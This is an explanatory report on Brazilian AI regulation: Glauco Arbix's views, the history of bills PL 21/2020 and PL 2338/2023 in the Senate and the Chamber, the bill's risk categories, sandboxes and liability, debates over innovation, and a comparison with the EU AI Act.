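# Glauco Arbix on regulating AI in Brazil and the Senate AI bill

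## Who Glauco Arbix is and what the two bills propose

Glauco Arbix is a Brazilian sociologist who studies innovation and writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and public policy. He is a professor at the University of São Paulo (USP) and has headed the federal research institute Ipea and the federal innovation agency Finep. He believes the state must set limits on AI without stifling innovation. Brazil's Congress has been considering AI bills since 2019, but none has become law.

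The two most relevant of those bills are PL 21/2020 and PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill). The first came from the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, and consists mainly of general principles with few binding duties. Senators shelved it in December 2024, when they passed the second, their own bill. The Senate bill sets a company's duties according to the risk its AI system poses and gives rights to the people the system affects. It went to the Chamber in March 2025.

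### Arbix's career

Revista USP's *Dossiê inteligência artificial na pesquisa científica* (2024), an issue of the university's quarterly that Arbix conceived and organised, lists him as a full professor of sociology and a former president of Ipea and Finep. Ipea, the Institute for Applied Economic Research, studies the economy and public policy for the federal government. Finep lends and grants public money to companies and universities for research and innovation. His government experience in those two posts was in analysing and financing innovation, since neither body is a regulator.

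He also does research at two USP centres. The Observatório da Inovação (Innovation Observatory) is part of the university's Institute of Advanced Studies, and the Center for Artificial Intelligence is a joint venture of USP, the São Paulo state research funder Fapesp and IBM. IBM sells AI, but its partnership in the centre has not stopped him from criticising the industry. In his introduction to the issue, he writes that AI is too important for a few giant corporations to have almost total control of it.

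The issue came out in the second quarter of 2024 and holds ten articles on AI in research, in fields including climate, medicine, farming and law. In his introduction, Arbix argues as a sociologist that AI is shaped by more than programmers, because economic and social tensions affect how people behave and eventually change the parameters of the statistical models. His proposals are closer to his work at Finep. He wants Brazil to train AI specialists urgently and to build a system around the data held by the public health service, the education institute Inep and the statistics office IBGE. He also wants a regulatory framework that sets limits without stifling creativity.

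### PL 21/2020

Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from the state of Ceará, filed PL 21/2020 in February 2020. According to Krost's *Projeto de Lei no 21/2020 e a regulação da inteligência artificial*, the bill was with the Chamber's committee on science, technology and communication by 12 February.

Most of the bill's substance is in Articles 3 to 6, which cover its aims, foundations, principles (including non-discrimination, transparency and safety) and guidelines for public bodies. The preference for minimal intervention is in the guidelines, under which public bodies were to write specific rules for AI only where strictly necessary and each sectoral regulator, such as the Central Bank for banking, was to deal with AI in its own field. Congress would impose very little directly on the companies that build or use AI.

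One argument for this design is that a banking supervisor knows more about credit scoring than Congress does and can change a rule faster than Congress can change a statute. But until a regulator acts, a company that ignores the principles has broken no specific obligation, and anyone harmed by its system must rely on older laws.

Critics attacked this point. FGV (2022), the research foundation Fundação Getulio Vargas, devoted part of a technical note to the absence of penalties for non-compliance and characterised Articles 3 to 6 as an "ethical frame". The note also discussed the urgency procedure, which lets the full Chamber vote without waiting for its committees to finish. Others had tried to improve the bill during the legislative process. Bruno Bioni, founder of the data protection organisation Data Privacy Brasil, spoke at a hearing of the science and technology committee. The organisation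 then submitted its *Nota Técnica* (2021), which ends with a table of suggested new wording.

The Chamber passed PL 21/2020 in September 2021, but debate over it continued. Pinheiro's *A regulação pela ética e a proposta de marco legal* (2024) uses the bill as a test case for whether ethics is enough to regulate AI or needs a legal framework to complement it. No statement by Arbix on the bill has been found, so his opinion of it is unknown.

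### The Committee of Jurists

The president of the Senado Federal (Federal Senate) set up the Committee of Jurists in 2022. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it. Opening one of its hearings, he described its task as helping to draft a *substitutivo*, a text that would entirely replace PL 21/2020 and two proposals from senators, PL 5.051/2019 and PL 872/2021.

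Hearings began on 28 April 2022. The Senado Federal's *Audiências Públicas* lists the first panel's guests as academics from three federal universities, a representative of the software industry association Abes and one from the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro. Their subject was what a law on AI should regulate. Later panels covered bias and discrimination, and how to design systems that people can trust. One guest on the first panel, Virgílio Almeida of the Federal University of Minas Gerais, later co-wrote the opening article of Arbix's *Revista USP* issue, but this professional connection doesn't show what Arbix thinks of the jurists' draft.

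Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed the draft in May 2023 as a separate bill, PL 2338/2023, rather than as a new version of PL 21/2020. In the law firm memo *Projeto de lei sobre inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), Campos Thomaz traced the text to the jurists' study of earlier Brazilian proposals and of foreign law, and called it largely inspired by European legislation. The European Union's AI Act was still a draft at that point.

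*Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) opens by stating that the law's purposes are to protect fundamental rights and ensure safe and reliable systems. Several of its values overlap with those of PL 21/2020, but the means differ. Developers would have to classify their own systems by risk, with some uses prohibited and others allowed under additional duties. The statute itself would impose those duties, so a regulator would no longer have to decide first that a rule was necessary.

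The two bills differ greatly in who has to act. Under PL 21/2020, anyone who wanted a binding rule had to persuade a public body to write one, whereas under PL 2338/2023 companies must do the classification themselves, even if their products turn out to pose little danger. Much of the later dispute over whether the bill would hinder innovation stems from this requirement.

### The Senate bill, 2023 to 2024

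The Senate created a temporary committee on AI on 15 August 2023, on Pacheco's initiative. Senator Eduardo Gomes was its rapporteur, the member who writes the committee's report and proposes the text for the vote. The committee had 120 days to examine the jurists' work and any newer bills, but it took almost sixteen months.

According to the procedural record in the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), Gomes read out a revised version of the bill on 4 July 2024. Five days later Senator Marcos Rogério asked to postpone the debate and the vote, and the committee agreed. On 4 September the committee held a hearing on self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own rules. Arbix was not among the five speakers. Two came from policy organisations in Washington and one from the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), the main lobby of Brazilian manufacturers.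 The other two were Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer, and Ronaldo Lemos of the Institute for Technology and Society.

Gomes presented another version on 28 November. The news site Brasil de Fato reported that the CNI, Google and Meta were still resisting the bill. The committee approved the text on 5 December, two days later than planned. By then senators had proposed almost 200 amendments, of which Gomes accepted 27 in full and more than 50 in part. The text that went to the floor had therefore been negotiated much more than the jurists' draft, and criticism of the 2023 version does not automatically apply to it.

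One of the last concessions concerned information integrity, roughly the reliability of what circulates online. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes removed several passages mentioning it to get a symbolic vote, in which parties agree beforehand and members do not register individual votes. He kept information integrity as one of the law's principles. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, said the cut removed a rather confusing provision and left the principle intact.

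The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. In the days before, senators had filed 45 more amendments. One senator withdrew 14 of them, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. The parties also dropped their requests for separate votes on individual points. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) attributed the smooth passage to a deal between the party blocs. Senators Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta still put their opposition on the record.

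In the same vote, the Senate declared PL 21/2020 and six other bills moot and archived them, according to the Senado Federal. Under Article 65 of the Constitution, the second house reviews a bill, and if it amends the bill, the bill returns to the house where it began. Because PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, senators have the last word on any changes the Chamber makes, whereas the Chamber would have had the last word if the Senate had amended PL 21/2020 instead.

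### In the Chamber since 2025

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. On 4 April the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ordered a special committee with 34 full members and 34 substitutes, according to Congresso em Foco's *Hugo determina criação de comissão especial para regulamentação da IA* (2025). Pacheco's draft concerned the "use" of AI, but the bill's title in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025) also covers its development and promotion.

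Luísa Canziani chaired the committee and Aguinaldo Ribeiro became its rapporteur. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) set out hearings until September, followed by the writing of the report, a debate and a vote. The deputies planned to start with a session on how to define AI and on the merits and drawbacks of different regulatory models. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted twelve hearings between 20 May and 30 September, so the first stage ran to plan.

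In March 2026 the bill was still before the Chamber, and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which advises on internet policy, was still asking for adequate time between Ribeiro's new text and the final vote so that people outside Congress could read it. On 8 June, PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026) covered an interview in which Motta said he aimed for a committee vote by 9 June and a vote of the full Chamber by the end of the month.

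He gave that up a day later. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber was still drafting its text and that Motta wanted to talk with the Senate before going further. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) also described Ribeiro's report as unfinished. Motta had good reason to talk first, because under Article 65 senators could undo whatever the deputies changed.

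By mid-July, the vote had been postponed until after the general election of October 2026, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The trade site described a regulatory vacuum for companies, which also had to meet strict demands from the Superior Electoral Court for the campaign. Rocha (2026), in the newspaper *Correio Braziliense*, listed AI among the business that Congress had left pending before the break, along with farm debt, fuel and strategic minerals, while 57 presidential vetoes also awaited a decision. In late August, Ribeiro was still rapporteur and was promoting the digital economy during the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

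The Senate's news service, Senado Notícias, reported on 1 October in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) that PL 2338/2023 was under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached. No report of a vote on it has surfaced since. The Chamber passed a different technology bill at the start of December 2026, and headlines about "regulating big tech" make it easy to confuse the two. Vilanova (2026) explained in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* that the December bill concerns competition and aims to stop large platforms from favouring their own products. It now goes to the Senate, while PL 2338/2023 remains in the Chamber.

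## Arbix's case for rules that leave room for innovation

Arbix set out his views on regulation in a 2024 essay, a remark at a banking fair in 2025, and a newspaper article and a speech in December 2025. Only the newspaper article, which he signed with two other people, mentions PL 2338/2023. He has said much more about what an AI law should achieve than about whether the Senate bill would achieve it.

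### The 2024 essay

In his introduction to the Revista USP issue, Arbix accepts that AI promises productivity gains but warns of adverse effects on jobs, inequality and democracy. He writes that every experiment raises ethical dilemmas, which justify the search for a regulatory framework that sets limits "sem asfixiar a criatividade e a inovação" (without suffocating creativity and innovation). He thinks governments everywhere have a duty to set such limits on research and development as well as on use, because otherwise they will always be reacting after the fact.

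As evidence of harm, Arbix cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that AI incidents and controversies grew 26-fold between 2012 and 2021. People also used far more AI in 2021, so the figure doesn't show that the average system became more dangerous. His other example is stronger and more specific. Researchers at the Allen Institute, a US research organisation, put questions to five popular chatbots in African American English and in standard English, and the answers differed. Developers try to remove such prejudice by having people mark which answers are acceptable, but Arbix reports that this training, like adding more data, can have almost the opposite effect.

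Arbix wants rules that leave room for innovation because he expects AI to help science. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system, predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. He also discusses a study in *Nature* of 45 million papers, which found that the number of papers had grown over the decades but the number of disruptive ones, which open new fields, had not. Researchers may be struggling with the volume of existing knowledge, short of money, avoiding risk because they are under pressure to publish, or close to exhausting their methods and theories. Arbix thinks AI could help with all of these problems. If so, a rule that kept Brazilian scientists from using it would do real damage.

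Brazil also lacks computing infrastructure, semiconductors and access to the databases behind large language models. A law can't supply those, so Arbix combines regulation with training and data policy in what he calls a national AI ecosystem, with its own rules and institutions. Without such an ecosystem, he expects Brazil to struggle to take part in creating the global bodies that will set limits on AI. He notes that 2023 brought many international initiatives, including the Bletchley Declaration, which Brazil signed at a summit in the United Kingdom, but few laws that could restrain anyone.

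In the essay, Arbix names neither bill and doesn't explain how to tell when a limit begins to suffocate innovation. For example, he doesn't discuss how large a fine should be or how much paperwork a small company can handle. Supporters and critics of the Senate bill could therefore both agree with his formula.

### Regulated industries that innovate

Arbix gave a reason to think regulation and innovation can be balanced when he spoke at FebrabanTech, the banking industry's technology fair, apparently in June 2025. He said heavily regulated sectors such as health, civil aviation and finance are among those that produce the most significant innovations. The only known account is in Data Privacy Brasil's *Regulation Won't Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil*, which gives the month and the edition of the fair. ITdaily's *FEBRABAN TECH 2025* lists the event for 10 to 12 June in São Paulo.

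No recording or transcript has surfaced, so Arbix's exact words and any qualifications he added are unknown. Data Privacy Brasil supports the Senate bill and used his remark to defend it, but did not report that he endorsed the bill.

The argument is effective against the blanket claim that regulation kills innovation. Aircraft manufacturers and drug companies operate under strict safety rules and still develop new products. Brazilian banks are a closer example. In a presentation available from the Câmara dos Deputados, the banking federation Febraban told the Chamber's AI committee that the sector's innovations included digital banks, machine learning and Open Finance, which lets customers share their financial data between institutions. It also pointed out that the Central Bank regulates and inspects banks and can punish them.

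But these examples can't show how much innovation the rules prevented, because nobody can count the products that never appeared. Companies in a regulated industry may innovate because of the rules, in spite of them, or for unrelated reasons. Safety rules can help a new product by making customers trust it, as when passengers board a new type of aircraft. They can also keep out competitors who would have developed something better.

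Company size also matters, because a large bank can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of customers, while a start-up with ten employees may have to pay for the same legal advice before it has any revenue. Estimating the Senate bill's cost would require examining its specific duties and how many small companies entered or left the market under comparable rules, a comparison Data Privacy Brasil does not offer.

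### The *Valor* article and the USP–Google chair

Arbix's most direct statement on the bill is *Uma IA responsável não emergirá de forma automática*, published in the business newspaper *Valor Econômico* in December 2025. He wrote it with Carlos Américo Pacheco, a retired professor at the State University of Campinas (not Senator Rodrigo Pacheco), and Alexandre Freire, a senior engineering director at Google responsible for privacy, safety and security. In it, they announced a new university chair, or research programme, on responsible AI.

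The three write that PL 2338/2023 would regulate AI by governing its risks, and that debate over how best to legislate is very active. They believe Brazil can go further, but that this requires a new mentality based on cooperation and experimentation, for example through regulatory sandboxes. They also call for major improvements in digital infrastructure and professional training, which they consider more than urgent.

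This describes the bill without endorsing or rejecting it. "Further" could mean a better law or better policy alongside the law, and the article contains no proposed amendments. Pacheco and colleagues do concede that existing rules, mostly made in another era, don't always protect society as they should. Because the text is joint, it shows what Arbix was willing to sign, but not which sentences he wrote or whether he would have put them differently on his own.

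Arbix gave his own view at the chair's launch on 2 December. In *De olho no futuro*, Arbix (2025) promised that the chair would confront the risks of AI with proposals for regulation that can "perfeitamente equilibrar" (perfectly balance) the safety of society and innovation. He was more confident here than in the essay, where he described a framework still to be found. He rejected both fascination with new technology and the apocalyptic view of it, and said that the course of AI is still in dispute. He didn't describe any of the proposals or mention the Senate bill.

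USP and Google created the chair at the university's Institute of Advanced Studies. It is to study regulation, the labour market and the safety of AI systems. Arbix said USP went to Google because Brazil has difficulty mastering AI and urgently needs to learn, absorb and develop it. He said the team can't design new algorithms itself but can find people who do. He expected that differences with the company might arise and wanted to settle them through dialogue and mutual respect.

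At the launch, Arbix introduced Pacheco as the person "we" had invited to lead the work. Arbix was clearly involved in setting up the chair, but neither the speech nor the article gives him a formal title in it. Neither text states the amount of funding or how USP and Google share the costs. The article mentions that Google is investing in a separate project, an engineering office at the Institute for Technological Research that is due to open in 2026. *Valor Econômico* disclosed that it would have a seat on the chair's council.

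By mid-2026 the chair was recruiting. Five people applied for a USP postdoctoral grant within the programme, and three were in the final ranking (IEA-USP, *Resultado final Edital 23/2026*, 2026).

Google's position on the bill is less clear. Brasil de Fato reported in December 2024 that the company was among those resisting it, but quoted no Google representative. Congresso em Foco's *Google defende regulamentação ousada e responsável para inteligência artificial no Brasil* covers a meeting at which Avni, a Google executive, told a Brazilian minister that "we need to be bold and responsible". Avni recommended investment in infrastructure, people and technological innovation, along with policies that make AI easier to adopt. These recommendations are general, and no Google statement on the provisions of PL 2338/2023 has surfaced. Arbix's call for limits that don't stifle innovation dates from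 2024, more than a year before the chair opened.

### How a regulatory sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a product under temporarily adapted rules. For example, a start-up with an AI system that decides who gets a small loan could apply to the regulator, explaining what is new about the system and which rules are unclear or hard to meet. The regulator would then decide which rules to adapt, how long the trial may last and how many customers may take part.

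During the trial, the start-up lends to real people and reports the results, perhaps including how often the system refuses applicants from different groups. The regulator can change the conditions or stop the trial. At the end, the start-up either meets the ordinary rules or withdraws the product. The regulator may also find that a rule serves no purpose and change it for everyone.

Senator Pacheco's 2023 draft of the bill followed this pattern. The competent authority could authorise a sandbox for companies that applied with a suitable project that included a plan for the end of the trial. It could also limit or interrupt the trial to protect fundamental rights, consumers and personal data. Participants remained liable for any harm they caused others.

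Senators kept sandboxes when they revised the draft. *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA* (Bioni, Mendes and Almeida, 2025) describes the bill that the Senate passed as a bet on sandboxes and on co-regulation, in which the state and companies develop rules together. Laura Schertel Mendes was the rapporteur of the Committee of Jurists, so she was defending a bill that grew out of her own work. The bill already provides for the sandboxes proposed in the *Valor* article, though the proposal may go further.

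The Senate bill also provides for easing companies' duties outside sandboxes. *Privacidade em Pauta*, a study by the Minas Gerais state industry federation (FIEMG), explains that sectoral regulators would define when to relax or waive duties for high-risk systems. They could also simplify the algorithmic impact assessment, a documented analysis of a system's possible harms to people's rights and the measures taken against them. Such a waiver could help many companies at once, not only those a regulator admits to a sandbox.

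For a small company, both depend on decisions that regulators haven't yet made. Applying for a sandbox also takes time and legal advice, and regulators need staff to supervise one. If they can handle only a few trials a year, most start-ups will face the ordinary rules from the beginning. Those start-ups may still benefit indirectly if the regulator learns from a trial and improves the rules.

### Would the Senate bill slow innovation?

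The stronger argument from business critics is against bad rules rather than all regulation. Priscila Ferreira, a lawyer specialising in digital law, said in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) that regulation is necessary but that bad rules are worse than none. She thinks the bill could impose compliance costs without providing the predictability that would justify them, and that start-ups and small companies would suffer most because they are the least able to absorb uncertainty. She counts about 1,400 Brazilian start-ups with AI as their central technology.

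One of Ferreira's concerns is the maximum fine of R$50 million per infraction. In 2024, Brazilian AI start-ups typically raised between R$10 million and R$50 million in a Series A, an early round of venture capital, so a single maximum fine could take all the money from a round. She argues that investors would take this risk into account even if regulators rarely imposed the maximum.

Companies may also not know which duties apply to them. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk under the EU AI Act, but in surveys 33% of European start-ups thought their products would be. The gap is not a precise measure of confusion, because one figure is a share of systems and the other a share of companies. Founders still have to decide whether to invest before a regulator settles whether their product is high-risk.

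Her figures on European costs are second-hand. She cites unnamed industry surveys for her estimate that compliance costs a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system €50,000 to €500,000. She also attributes part of a 15% fall in venture capital for European AI start-ups in 2024 to worries about regulation. By her own account, the EU began to implement its law only in 2025, so the law could have contributed to the fall only through investors' expectations. Neither figure measures the cost of the Brazilian bill, which has different rules.

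According to FIEMG, the bill would require a company using a high-risk system to document its operation, test its reliability, record the degree of human supervision and check for discriminatory results. Developers would have to keep records and carry out their own tests. The impact assessment would come before the system reaches the market, and the developer would have to share it with the sectoral regulator. Much of this work costs about the same whether a company has a hundred customers or a million, which supports Ferreira's point about small firms. The bill does let companies combine the assessment with the report that data protection law may already require.

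Companies would also find it hard to know in advance which standard of liability a judge would apply. According to FIEMG's study of the text that the Senate passed, a claimant might have to prove fault, might benefit from a presumption of fault or might not need to show fault at all, depending on the system's risk and autonomy and on the companies involved. Ferreira therefore describes the rules too broadly when she says that developers and operators would be jointly liable for harm without proof of fault. She warns that a small shop that merely hired an AI tool could pay for a technical failure beyond its control. FIEMG suggests that compulsory insurance could compensate victims and make costs more predictable.

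Ferreira wants the bill to divide liability more carefully, define its technical terms better and give start-ups and small companies their own rules. She also asks for coordination with existing regulators and a clear transition period with government support. Arbix has no known statement on any of these proposals.

Supporters of the bill reply that most of its burden would fall on the riskiest systems. Bioni and colleagues note that an AI system for irrigation and fertilisation on a farm would need no impact assessment, while one that decides who receives social assistance would. This is a good answer for a farm start-up, but it doesn't help a small company whose only product is high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants.

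They also argue that regulation brings legal certainty. Data Privacy Brasil quotes Dario Durigan of the Ministry of Finance, who said that regulation brings predictability and attracts investment. The organisation adds that neither the consumer protection code nor the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, has harmed the market economy. A statute would end the uncertainty about whether Brazil will regulate AI. But the Senate bill leaves many details to regulators, including who qualifies for relief, so companies would gain much of the promised certainty only after regulators had written their rules.

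Doing nothing also hurts business, because honest companies lose customers when people stop trusting digital services. Zanatta (2025), in *Impactos socioeconômicos das IAs*, told the FebrabanTech audience that inaction could erode social trust and give Brazil a reputation as the country of automated scams. He wanted the bill passed in 2025, along with specific criminal offences for large-scale AI fraud and closer cooperation between the police, the Ministry of Justice and the data protection authority. The bill's duties on developers would do little to stop criminals who ignore them, and Zanatta's other proposals address fraud more directly.

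The bill's defenders cite Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, more often than any other example. Data Privacy Brasil and Bioni and colleagues both attribute it to cooperation between the Central Bank and financial institutions in a heavily regulated environment, and they see the same logic in the Senate bill. Pix shows that a regulator and private companies can produce a very successful innovation together. But the Central Bank built and runs Pix itself, which is quite different from requiring a start-up to assess and document its own product. Pix is better evidence for giving AI regulators technical skill and money than for the claim that complying with the bill would be cheap.

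## How the Senate bill classifies risk, and how Europe does it

A company's obligations under the Senate bill would depend mostly on the risk category of its AI system. The bill prohibits uses of excessive risk, puts extra duties on high-risk uses and leaves everything else with a few general obligations. The EU AI Act is similar. Arbix is not known to have commented on the bill's categories or on the European law, apart from a line in the *Valor* article he co-signed that the bill would regulate AI by governing its risks. But in 2020 he wrote at length about opaque algorithms, a problem that several of the rights in the bill are meant to address.

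### The preliminary assessment

Article 12 allows a company to assess its own system before selling or using it, to determine its risk category. The 2023 draft required this assessment for every system, and a supplier who concluded that a system was not high-risk had to keep a record of the reasoning. In his report of 3 December 2024, *Complementação de Voto*, Senator Gomes explained that the assessment had become a good practice instead of an obligation, out of respect for economic freedom.

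Companies still have a reason to do the assessment, because it can count in their favour under Article 50, on penalties, and give them priority when they need a conformity assessment. Sectoral regulators may allow a simpler version or none at all.

The same duties apply to a high-risk system whether or not anyone has assessed it, so a careful company will still want to know whether its system is high-risk. But the change removes evidence, because without a written record a regulator investigating a harmful system will find it hard to tell whether the company misjudged the risk or never considered it.

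In *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing for deputies, Coalizão Direitos na Rede asks the Chamber to make the assessment compulsory again, with relief for start-ups and small firms. The coalition of more than 50 civil society organisations argues that this would not hold back innovation, because Article 1 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. The exemption protects laboratories, but a start-up launching its first product would still have to do the assessment unless a regulator waived it.

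### Excessive risk

Article 13 prohibits systems intended to induce people to behave in ways that harm their health, safety or other fundamental rights, or to exploit their vulnerabilities for that purpose. It also prohibits systems intended to predict from someone's personality or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime, and systems intended to help produce or spread child sexual abuse material. Public bodies may not use illegitimate or disproportionate universal scoring to decide people's access to goods, services or public policies. The last two bans cover autonomous weapons and, with exceptions, live biometric identification at a distance in public places.

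Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, give the example of a mobile app that helps young people make harmful substances from household products. The bill would prohibit the app but would not stop scientists from using AI to develop antibiotics. Their analysis covers the text the Senate committee approved on 5 December 2024. According to the Senado Federal, the full Senate then changed only some wording in Article 44.

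Coalizão Direitos na Rede objects to the words "intended to" in the ban. It argues that intention is hard to prove, and that a tool capable of generating child abuse material would be legal as long as nobody had built it for that purpose. The same article requires developers to take measures against prohibited uses of their systems, which answers part of the objection. But the bill would be clearer if the ban depended on what a system does.

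Crime prediction also falls into two categories. Article 13 prohibits systems that judge the risk of a crime from personality or past behaviour, while Article 14 lists as high-risk the systems that administrative authorities use to predict offences by profiling individuals. A police force and a regulator could easily disagree about which article applies. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants to move all such prediction to the prohibited list.

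### High risk and the algorithmic impact assessment

The twelve entries in Article 14 include software that selects students or job applicants, decides on promotions and dismissals, determines who receives social benefits, or prioritizes emergency calls. Others concern courts, criminal investigation, border control, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, infrastructure such as water and electricity, and the recognition of emotions.

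Many entries on the high-risk list apply only above a threshold. Software for university admissions is high-risk if it is a determining factor in who gets in, and a medical system is high-risk if it poses significant risks to physical or mental health. These conditions keep minor tools out of the category, but they let companies argue that a human made the real decision.

A company with a high-risk system must test and document it, as FIEMG's study describes. It must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before launch and update the assessment throughout the system's life. Zanatta and Rielli explain that this duty falls on the developer or the company that applies the system, in proportion to its role. Companies may choose their own method, but they must at least examine the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures against harm and how well those measures work.

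A company that sells software for screening job applicants would have to check, for instance, whether the software rejects more women than men with similar qualifications, correct the problem and check whether the correction worked. If the company had bought the underlying model from another firm, it could request the necessary information from that firm, subject to trade secrets. Further regulation will specify when the company must share the result with its sectoral regulator. An earlier version of the bill let workers take part in preparing these assessments, but Gomes removed that provision at the request of the industry lobby CNI.

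The high-risk list is open, so regulators can add uses to it. They must first give reasons, allow public participation and analyse the likely effects of the new rule. Gomes defended this design by arguing that a fixed list would unfairly favour companies whose equally dangerous systems were not on it. With an open list, however, a start-up can't be sure its product won't later be classed as high-risk.

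Regulators would have less freedom to regulate social media. On 3 December Gomes removed internet platforms' systems from the high-risk list, calling the entry too generic and citing freedom of expression. Two days later the committee accepted an amendment by Senator Marcos Rogério that leaves rules on AI used to moderate and recommend content to a separate law.

### What affected people gain

The bill gives everyone affected by an AI system three rights, whatever the system's level of risk: to know that they are dealing with AI, to have their privacy and data protected, and to demand the correction of unlawful or abusive discrimination.

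People affected by a high-risk system also have the right to an explanation of its decision, to contest the decision, and to have a human review it. A rejected job applicant could ask why the software ranked her so low and have a person review her application. The explanation must be free and in simple language, but the company may withhold trade secrets and has to respect these rights only as far as the state of the art allows.

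In the 2023 draft, available from the Senado Federal, these rights applied whether or not a system was high-risk.

| Subject | 2023 draft | Text the Senate passed |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory | Optional |
| Prohibited uses | Harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public bodies | The same three, plus crime prediction, child sexual abuse material, autonomous weapons and live biometric identification in public, with exceptions |
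| Credit scoring | High-risk | Not on the list |
| Biometric identification | High-risk | High-risk only for recognising emotions |
| AI in health | All applications high-risk | High-risk only where it aids diagnosis or procedures and poses significant risks |
| Right to an explanation | For anyone affected, within 15 days, extendable once | For people affected by high-risk systems, within a reasonable time |

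Senators banned more uses but reduced the duties on many of those they left legal. Of the uses they removed from the high-risk list, credit scoring probably affects the most people. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants it restored because studies have found a high risk of unfair discrimination, and because people often need credit to exercise other rights.

### Unlocking a phone and scanning a crowd

Face recognition shows how the articles work together. When someone unlocks a phone with their face, the software compares it with the one the owner stored. The manufacturer may carry out a preliminary assessment under Article 12. The ban in Article 13 doesn't apply, because it concerns identification at a distance in places open to the public.

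Article 14 doesn't apply either, because its entry on biometrics exempts systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a specific person is who they claim to be. The manufacturer needs no impact assessment, though the owner keeps the three general rights. If the phone recognised dark-skinned owners less reliably, they could invoke the right to non-discrimination. If the manufacturer added a feature that inferred the owner's mood, the system would become high-risk, because the entry covers emotion recognition and confirming identity would no longer be the only purpose.

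Now suppose that cameras in a metro station compare every passing face with a police list. Article 13 prohibits this unless one of four exceptions applies:

- Investigators have a judge's prior authorisation, reasonable evidence against a suspect and no other way to obtain the proof, and the offence is not a minor one.
- Police are looking for a missing person or the victim of a crime, or someone's life or physical safety is in serious and immediate danger.
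- Police catch someone in the act of a crime punishable by more than two years in prison, and inform a judge immediately.
- Police are recapturing a fugitive or enforcing an arrest warrant or another restriction ordered by a court.

The fourth exception could allow much of what the ban forbids. To find one person with an outstanding warrant, the system has to scan everyone who walks past. Because a large city always has people with outstanding warrants, police could justify running the cameras permanently. The bill does require the use to be proportionate and strictly necessary, and an official must review each match.

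The 2023 draft was stricter about police use. It required a separate federal law and a judge's authorisation before police could use continuous identification in public. In the Senate's text, the exceptions need no further law, and only the first expressly requires a judge to approve use of the technology beforehand.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants a complete ban on such systems in public security. It cites mistaken identifications, including a man whom police detained at a stadium, and warns that errors affect Black people most. It also complains that the bill doesn't assign a risk level to the permitted uses. According to Zanatta and Rielli, public authorities that identify people with biometric systems must carry out an impact assessment, which fills part of this gap. The coalition's wording would create another gap by limiting the ban to public security. The Senate's text has no such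 limit and would also cover a shopping centre that scanned its customers.

### The EU AI Act compared

The Senate bill and the EU AI Act both prohibit harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and some crime prediction. The Brazilian ban on social scoring covers only public bodies, while the European one also covers private companies. The EU also prohibits emotion recognition at work and in schools, which the Senate bill treats as high-risk. It bans the untargeted collection of face images from the internet too, which Article 13 of the Senate bill doesn't mention. The Senate bill bans autonomous weapons, while the EU Act does not apply to military systems.

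The EU restricts police use of live face recognition more tightly. Police may use it to search for suspects only in connection with listed serious crimes, and they need prior authorisation except in urgent cases. But the European ban applies only to law enforcement, so data protection law would govern the shopping centre's use instead.

Both high-risk lists cover employment, education, public benefits, policing, borders and justice. The clearest difference is credit. Euronews (2025) gives assessing loan applications as a typical high-risk use in Europe, along with analysing CVs and marking school exams. European companies that believe a listed use of their system is not high-risk must document why. Brazilian senators made a similar duty optional.

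The EU requires basic documentation from nearly all developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and adds more duties for models with systemic risk. It presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Gomes rejected amendments that would have limited the Brazilian duties to high-risk systems, and explained that the duties apply to general-purpose and generative AI with systemic risk. The bill defines systemic risk as the potential for significant harm to individual and social rights. Brazilian regulators would therefore have to judge potential harm in cases where European regulators can start from the computing threshold.

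The Senate bill gives individuals more protection than the EU Act does. The EU Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain important decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but leaves human review mainly to data protection law. The Brazilian bill itself includes rights to an explanation, to contest decisions and to human review. It also requires an impact assessment for every high-risk system, while the EU Act requires a comparable assessment mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

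Maximum fines are far higher in Europe. A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €10 billion, that is up to €700 million. The Senate bill caps fines at R$50 million per infraction and, for private companies, at 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil. A large technology company could easily absorb such a fine, while for a start-up with little revenue the 2% cap would be the lower limit.

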